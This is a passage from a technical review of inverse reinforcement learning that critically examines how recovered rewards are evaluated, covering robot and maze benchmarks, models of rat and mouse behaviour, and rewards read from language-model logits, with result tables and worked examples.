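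The success rate also depends on tuning. In the smallest maze, it fell from 98% to 57% when Chen and colleagues halved the margin by which recorded actions must beat nearby ones, and to 61% when they doubled it. Like IQ-Learn's temperature, this margin could not be chosen from demonstrations alone.

Removing the offset that calibrates the value of each state lowered performance on every task tested. Apart from its effect on states that end an episode, an exact offset only shapes the reward, so it should not change which policy is optimal. Performance probably fell because a badly calibrated reward is harder for networks to fit and for a new agent to learn from. A retraining score therefore depends on both how accurate the reward is and how easy it is to optimize.

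In another test, Chen and colleagues compared two reference policies on simulated robots. The expert's return is in the last column.

| Robot | Uniform reference | Gaussian reference | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 285 | 208 | 316 |
| Walker | 4,933 | 4,722 | 5,861 |
| Hopper | 3,414 | 3,868 | 4,098 |

Which reference policy worked better depended on the robot. Chen and colleagues conclude that the recovered reward changes with the assumed reference policy, and that demonstrations alone are not enough to separate an unknown reference policy from the reward.

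The Push-T and pen task evaluations tested whether each reward could tell good trajectories from bad ones. Each set had equal numbers of both, so guessing would be right half the time. An offline version of ML-IRL classified only 43% of the Push-T trajectories correctly, although its rewards had a Pearson correlation of 0.45 with the true ones on individual samples. A reward that is partly right about individual samples can therefore still fail to identify which trajectories are good.

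### BiCQL-ML and Q-based variational IRL

Park reports that BiCQL-ML, which alternates between fitting a reward and a conservative Q-function, consistently outperformed behavioural cloning, ValueDICE and DAC, an adversarial imitation method that normally trains with access to the environment. The tests used simulated robots in MuJoCo and datasets from the D4RL benchmark. Park presents the results as evidence of better reward alignment and robustness. But behavioural cloning does not aim to recover a reward, so outperforming it is mainly evidence about behaviour.

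The main results for QVIRL, the Bayesian method that derives uncertainty about the reward from uncertainty about Q, also concern behaviour. Bajgar and colleagues report strong performance in apprenticeship learning, which aims to act well under the expert's unknown reward. They tested QVIRL on grid worlds, LunarLander, a highway-driving simulator and two Atari games, using both fixed demonstrations and demonstrations that the method requested. They describe it as the first Bayesian IRL method shown to train from raw pixels. This is progress in scale, but a good policy does not show that the reported uncertainty about the reward is correct.

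A Bayesian method should also be tested for calibration. Over many problems, its 90% ranges should contain the true reward about 90% of the time. This test can be misleading if the test rewards come from the same prior that the method assumes. In the two-state example with independent standard normal priors, the estimated reward for x was 0.40 ± 0.64, within one standard deviation of the true value of 1. If the true rewards were instead those in the row "Q in B raised by 10", the expert would behave exactly as before, so the posterior would be unchanged, but the true reward for x would be 11, more than 16 standard deviations from the estimate. A calibration test should therefore include rewards that are unlikely under the prior.

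### Do the recovered rewards transfer?

For many users, the most relevant test is to recover a reward in one environment, then use it unchanged to train a new agent under different dynamics. Piot, Geist and Pietquin came close to this in 2013 with experiments on perturbed dynamics, but their IRL methods could use full knowledge of the dynamics.

Garg and colleagues tested IQ-Learn with changes in the spacecraft's starting position and in the robot arm's target. With 50 demonstrations and access to the environment, IQ-Learn earned 926 on the robot-arm task, compared with 325 for behavioural cloning and 440 for GAIL. This shows that IQ-Learn can adapt while it is still learning. It does not show whether the recovered reward would be useful to another agent, because they did not freeze the reward and give it to a new one. Garg and colleagues also warn that the rewards depend on the dynamics,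 which is another reason for caution.

They suggest training an explicit reward model from the finished Q-function, but such a model would copy any shaping in the implied reward. They also propose a variant that learns rewards depending only on the state, citing earlier claims that such rewards generalize between environments. In a maze, the recovered reward was high on all sides of the target, as desired. The numerical results for this variant were returns in the original tasks, again with access to the environment, so they do not test whether such rewards generalize.

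Chen and colleagues evaluated their retrained agents only in the original environments. Neither their paper nor the IQ-Learn paper tests transfer to changed dynamics or reports an EPIC or STARC distance.

The results below are grouped by what they measure. Numbers in different rows are not comparable.

| Measure | Method and task | Result | Was the reward learned offline? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
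| Correlation of episode totals | IQ-Learn on Hopper and CartPole | 0.99 on each; on Hopper, GAIL 0.90 and SQIL 0.72 | Not stated | Garg and colleagues |
| Correlation, steps or totals not stated | IQ-Learn on LunarLander, Half-Cheetah and Pong | 0.92, 0.86 and 0.67 | Not stated | Garg and colleagues |
| Correlation per state-action sample, average of six tasks | Loop-free method | Pearson 0.77, Spearman 0.85 | Yes, with extra data from a reference policy | Chen and colleagues |
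| Correlation per state-action sample, average of six tasks | IQ-Learn | Pearson 0.53, Spearman 0.64 | No | Chen and colleagues |
| Average percentage error, 1,000 buses | GLADIUS, with a known anchor reward | 0.52% | Yes | Kang and colleagues |
| Average percentage error, 1,000 buses | IQ-Learn, without an anchor | 113% | Yes | Kang and colleagues |
| Success of a new agent in the original environment | Loop-free method in three mazes | 98%, 39% and 31% | Yes, but the new agent trained in the environment | Chen and colleagues |
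| Performance against imitation baselines | BiCQL-ML on MuJoCo and D4RL | Better than cloning, DAC and ValueDICE | Yes | Park |
| Apprenticeship learning | QVIRL on grids, LunarLander, highway driving and Atari | Strong performance | Both fixed and requested demonstrations | Bajgar and colleagues |

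## What have these methods shown on animal behaviour and language models?

Nobody has a record of the true rewards that guide a rat, or the people whose writing trains a language model. Researchers therefore have to check the rewards they infer against other evidence, such as choices left out of the training data, the effect of silencing neurons, a score for the finished task or human preferences between two texts.

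### Decoding a rat's choices from its neurons

NeuRL, the method of Kalweit and colleagues, connects a reward from inverse action-value iteration with brain activity. Rats held down a lever for 1.6 seconds until they felt a vibration, then had 0.6 seconds to release it for sugar water. The recordings covered 30 neurons over 104 trials in one rat and 33 neurons over 184 trials in another. NeuRL has three steps:

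1. Infer a reward for staying and for releasing in each 0.2-second interval.
2. Train a function that predicts this reward from the firing of the neurons.
3. For new neural signals, predict the rewards, compute Q-values from them and use the Boltzmann rule to get the probability of release.

Most decoders instead go straight from firing to action. The table shows how often each method predicted the interval of release in held-out trials.

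| Method | Rat 1, exact | Rat 1, within two intervals | Rat 2, exact | Rat 2, within two intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRL | 36% | 59% | 44% | 70% |
| Neural-network classifier | 21% | 37% | 34% | 52% |
| Logistic regression | 15% | 29% | 33% | 47% |
| Random | 4% | 29% | 12% | 46% |

NeuRL did best by a clear margin, but how much the neurons contributed is unclear. The reward from step 1 has one value for each interval and action, and the network in step 2 also received the time since the press. The network could therefore fit its targets from the time alone and predict the same release on every trial. The comparison lacks a baseline that always predicts the rat's most common release time.

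Intervening on the brain provides a better test. Kalweit and colleagues identified ten neurons that run from an area for planning forelimb movements to one for executing them. When they set the firing of 60% of these neurons to zero in the model, the simulated rat released later if they did so during the response window, but not during the hold period. They then used light to suppress the same pathway in four other rats and found the same pattern. The two supervised decoders did not reproduce this pattern.

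This test could distinguish between rewards that differ only by shaping, which a test on held-out choices cannot do. Each such reward gives the neurons different weights in step 2, so silencing the neurons changes the predicted behaviour by a different amount. However, the simulation's linear model had at least 30 weights fitted to only about a dozen time intervals, so the data did not determine the weights. The real and simulated rats were also different animals, so only the direction of the effect was comparable.

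### Fitting several rewards and the switches between them

A mouse may look for water for a while and then go home. Zhu and colleagues model this with a small number K of reward functions, which they call intentions, and a Markov chain that gives the probability of switching from one to another at each step. Nobody observes the intentions, so their method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, infers them together with the rewards. It starts from a random guess and repeats three steps:

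1. Compute the Boltzmann policy for each current reward. For every recorded decision, calculate the probability that each intention was active, given all the choices before and after it.
2. Re-estimate the probability of switching from intention i to j as the expected number of such switches divided by the expected number of steps spent in i.
3. Assign each decision to an intention at random with the probabilities from step 1, and run inverse Q-learning separately on each set of decisions.

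Suppose a thirsty mouse turns left at a junction 90% of the time and a tired one 20% of the time. Both intentions are equally likely at first, and an intention lasts to the next step with probability 0.95. If the mouse turns left, the probability that it was thirsty is 0.82. If it turns left again at the next step, at a junction of the same kind, the probability that it was thirsty at the first junction rises to 0.94.

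Each policy comes from Q-values that contain only one reward, so the modelled mouse plans as if its current intention will never change. A real mouse that expects to tire might stay nearer the exit, and the method would have to treat this as part of the mouse's reward for being there.

### How well did the animal models predict?

In the first animal dataset, two groups of ten mice, one of them short of water, moved freely through a dark labyrinth of 127 nodes for seven hours. Zhu and colleagues used 200 trajectories from the water-restricted group and 207 from the other, holding out 20% for testing. Hierarchical inverse Q-learning predicted the held-out choices of both groups better than dynamic IRL, which models the reward as a weighted combination of several maps, with weights that change smoothly over time. Models with two intentions scored best for each group on a criterion that penalizes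 extra parameters.

Some of this advantage may come from how they selected runs. They ran their method from ten random initializations and kept the run with the highest likelihood on the test set, so the held-out score is too optimistic by an unknown amount.

Comparing the two groups of mice offers an outside check, because the algorithm received no information about thirst. In the water-restricted group, one inferred policy led straight to the water and the other led back to the entrance, and the water policy usually came first. In the other group, the early policy wandered through the maze. The researchers chose the names "thirsty", "tired" and "exploring" for these policies, but the difference between the groups is what one would expect when only one is water-restricted.

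The second dataset came from nine mice choosing between two spouts, only one of which gave water. The rewarded side changed after the mouse had learned it. The state was the mouse's last three choices and their outcomes, and the model needed no transition probabilities. Models with several intentions predicted held-out choices substantially better than models with one. The criterion supported two or three intentions, and Zhu and colleagues chose three because of how they could be interpreted biologically.

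- In "exploitation", the mouse stayed after a success and switched after an error. It was right 86% of the time.
- In the "disengaged" mode, it tended to stay after a success but chose at random after an error, and was right 64% of the time.
- In "exploration", it switched sides whether or not it had just won, and was right 56% of the time.

The high score for exploitation is not independent confirmation, because staying after a success and switching after an error is the best strategy in this task. The timing of exploration is more informative, because exploration occurred mainly just after the rewarded side changed and lasted only a few trials, although the model received information about the change only through the mouse's recent outcomes.

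Zhu and colleagues describe the recovered reward functions as interpretable, but they actually interpret the policies, where the mice went, and when the mice switched between intentions. Every intention has its own free constant in each state, so the fit does not determine whether a thirsty mouse wants water more than a tired one wants to go home. Held-out choices cannot settle this either, just as they could not in AVRIL's test on intensive-care records.

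### Why does text suit the inverse Bellman equation?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is that text with the token added. This transition is deterministic, so using a single next state causes no double-sampling bias. It is also known in advance, so the next state is available even for tokens that no demonstrator wrote, which solves one of the coverage problems of other offline data.

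For each context, a language model produces one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities with the same formula as the Boltzmann rule at temperature 1, so we can read the logits as Q-values and their log-sum-exp as V. Under this reading, training by next-token prediction is behavioural cloning, since it maximizes the probability of the tokens people wrote.

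### Training language models with an inverse soft-Q loss

In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models with a version of IQ-Learn's offline loss and compared it with plain maximum likelihood. They wrote the weight of the squared penalty as λ instead of 1/4α, so maximum likelihood is the case λ = 0. They tested T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters and a small PaLM2 model on school mathematics (GSM8k), two kinds of summarization (XSUM and TLDR) and English-to-German translation (WMT22).

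The penalized loss improved task performance slightly and the diversity of the generated text more clearly. In translation, maximum likelihood had a test-set score of 32.3 in BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. The penalized loss scored between 33.7 and 35.7 across seven values of λ from 0.05 to 1, so the improvement did not depend on careful tuning. For the T5 models, each update took 4% to 44% longer.

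When Wulfmeier and colleagues trained on small parts of the XSUM data, maximum likelihood overfitted and its performance fell over time, while the penalized version kept performing well. Adding an entropy bonus to maximum likelihood did not give the same protection. The penalty therefore seems to be a useful regularizer for text, but the implied reward could still be wrong even when the text is better.

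To check the reward itself, they compared its total over each generated text with the task's usual score.

| Task and score | Rank correlation, inverse soft-Q | Rank correlation, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| TLDR, overlap with a reference summary (ROUGE-1) | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| WMT22, BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| GSM8k, correct answer (with calculator) | 0.17 | −0.02 |

These figures come from an online version that also trained on samples from the model, which gave it worse text to compare with the demonstrations. Wulfmeier and colleagues found such data important for consistent correlations, so the table is weak evidence about rewards learned from demonstrations alone. The maximum-likelihood column makes it seem less likely that a reward can be found in an ordinary language model.

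### Reading a reward from a finished model

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that such a reward is there anyway. Developers usually tune chat systems with a separate reward model, trained on many human judgements about which of two responses is better. Li, Xu and colleagues propose to replace it with the inverse Bellman equation applied to the logits of an existing model. At temperature 1, with f(s,a) for the logits and no discounting, their "endogenous reward" is

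r(s,a) = f(s,a) − log Σ_b exp f(s′,b).

IQ-Learn's offline objective without the penalty is the log-likelihood of the demonstrations. Next-token prediction maximizes the same log-likelihood, so the logits f of a fully trained model solve the inverse problem and can be used as the Q-function.

This is correct, but the logits are only one solution among infinitely many. Suppose a token has a logit of 5 and the log-sum-exp in the next context is 8, so the token's reward is −3. Adding 10 to every logit in the next context doesn't change the probabilities there or the training loss, but it lowers the first token's reward to −13 and raises the reward of whichever token follows by 10. The proof applies equally to both sets of logits.

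Wulfmeier and colleagues had already noted in 2024 that, when they started training from an existing model's logits, only the differences between actions had to be accurate and the state value could be "arbitrarily inaccurate". Their penalty then adjusted the constants. The endogenous reward is computed without this adjustment.

It is unclear what could justify using the raw logits. The constants in a real network depend on its initial weights, its architecture and any regularization during training, none of which is evidence about what the writers wanted. If a developer added a penalty that pushed the log-sum-exp of the logits towards zero in every context, the reward would become log π(a|s). Without such a penalty, the same text and the same probabilities could yield quite different rewards for individual tokens.

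### Does the free constant matter for whole responses?

Adding up the rewards over a response removes nearly all of the constants. If the value after the last token is zero, the total is

Σ r(s,a) = log π(response | prompt) + V(prompt).

(Li, Xu and colleagues get this zero by setting all Q-values after the end to zero. Strictly, the soft value would then be the logarithm of the vocabulary size, but that is the same for every response.)

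When we compare two responses to the same prompt, V(prompt) also cancels, so the objection does not affect the comparison. But inverse reinforcement learning then adds little, because it ranks the responses by their probability under the language model, and we could compute that ranking without a Q-function. With a discount below 1, the constants would not cancel and could change the ranking.

Comparisons between different prompts still contain V(prompt). This may partly explain the near-zero correlations for the maximum-likelihood rewards in the table above, since Wulfmeier and colleagues calculated those correlations across whole validation sets. The same rewards could still rank responses to a single prompt well.

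Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity, so their theorems concern preferences and policies instead of the reward itself.

### What do the theorems prove?

The first theorem bounds how far the preferences implied by the endogenous reward can be from those implied by the true reward. At temperature 1, for responses of H tokens, the total variation distance between them is at most Hε/2, where ε is the largest error in the model's log-probability for any token in any context. With 500 tokens and an error of 0.01, the bound is 2.5, which is uninformative because this distance can never exceed 1.

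The theorem also assumes that the writers are Boltzmann-rational experts for the true reward, so that the better a response is, the more often they write it. This might be close enough to true for carefully chosen demonstrations. But a general collection of text contains common mistakes, and the endogenous reward would favour a common mistake over a rare correct answer.

The second theorem bounds how far a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward falls short of the expert's return. This bound grows in proportion to Hε, while the bound for the original model grows with H²ε. Li, Xu and colleagues call this the first theoretical proof that reinforcement learning is effective for language models. But both are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the trained policy has a smaller shortfall than the original model.

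The formula for the total reward implies that, without an entropy bonus, the best policy always gives the response with the highest probability under the original model. The reward adds no new information about which response is right. If the model can give only a right or a wrong response to a question, training raises a 60% chance of being right to 100%, but lowers a 40% chance to 0%.

### Benchmarks for the endogenous reward

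RM-Bench tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. Li, Xu and colleagues computed the endogenous reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model. The table compares it with two reward models trained on preferences and with a generative verifier, which prompts the same Qwen model to judge whether a response is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score.

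| Accuracy (%) | Average | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 70.2 | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 69.5 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 |
| Generative verifier | 64.6 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 |

The endogenous reward's lead over the Skywork model is only 0.1 points and comes entirely from chat. On maths and code it is behind both trained reward models, and on the hard pairs it does no better than chance. Chat models like this one have usually been trained on human preferences. If this one has, its logits already contain the kind of information the method is supposed to do without. A model trained only on next-token prediction would be a fairer test of whether the method can match trained reward models without preference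 data.

The reward also changes with instructions. Given a system prompt for one of four fields, such as academic work or entertainment, it predicted the preferences of people in that field with 63% to 77% accuracy, and each prompt did best on its own field. This is useful in practice and expected of a log-probability, since a prompt changes which responses are likely.

In a final experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own endogenous reward, and its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. The largest gain was on Minerva, from 12.1 to 22.8, and the smallest was on the AIME 2024 competition problems, from 19.0 to 20.4. In their example, the original model drifted into nonsense and Python code, while the trained model gave a short, clear solution. This is consistent with training that makes the model favour its most likely responses. Lowering the sampling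 temperature also favours likely responses, so comparing the trained model with the original at a lower temperature would show whether the training did anything more.

### Later work on rewards in logits

A few months later, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar equivalence in *Beyond Imitation* for models fine-tuned on demonstrations. They also proved that an accurate policy implies an accurate reward, but that proof requires a strongly convex penalty on the reward, and their equivalence holds only without one. The proof therefore does not show that the reward in the logits is accurate.

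Their practical method drops V. It rewards each token by

log π(a|s) − log π_half(a|s),

where π_half is the same model halfway through fine-tuning. Tokens that became more likely in the second half get a positive reward. Subtracting π_half is not shaping, so this reward can have a different best policy from log π alone.

The subtraction is there to correct for length. Log-probabilities are never positive, so a longer response tends to have a lower total. A response of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each has a total of −13.9, while one of 200 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a total of −21.1.

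Li, Vu and colleagues trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and asked GPT-4o to compare each model's responses with those of the fine-tuned model it started from. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the newly trained model's responses on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions.

| Reward | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60.6% | 57.3% | 61.0% | 66.7% |
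| V from the logits kept | 58.8% | 55.0% | 53.9% | 63.5% |
| log π alone | 49.8% | 46.6% | 44.5% | 50.6% |

Keeping V lowered the win rate by 1.8 to 8.9 points across this and two other benchmarks. Shaping should not change which policy is best, so the drop must come from training. Li, Vu and colleagues attribute it to noise in V. Arbitrary constants would have the same effect.

With log π alone, the trained model lost to the model it started from in 11 of the 12 comparisons. This result is relevant to the endogenous reward because its total for a response is the log-probability plus a term for the prompt. The gains in mathematics may therefore not carry over to open-ended writing, where a policy can raise its reward by stopping early.

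In 2026, other papers repeated the original claim. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, states it with its assumptions of near-optimal demonstrations and deterministic transitions, and notes that the reward is equivalent to a log-probability up to shaping. *LC-ERD* (2026) goes further and concludes that the logits *are* the soft Q-function because the two objectives have the same set of solutions. But adding any constant to the logits, chosen separately for each context, gives another solution, so being a solution does not identify a single Q-function.

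Researchers who use the token rewards could test how much this matters by adding a random constant to all the logits in each context before computing the rewards. The model's probabilities would not change, so any change in the results would come from the choice of constants.
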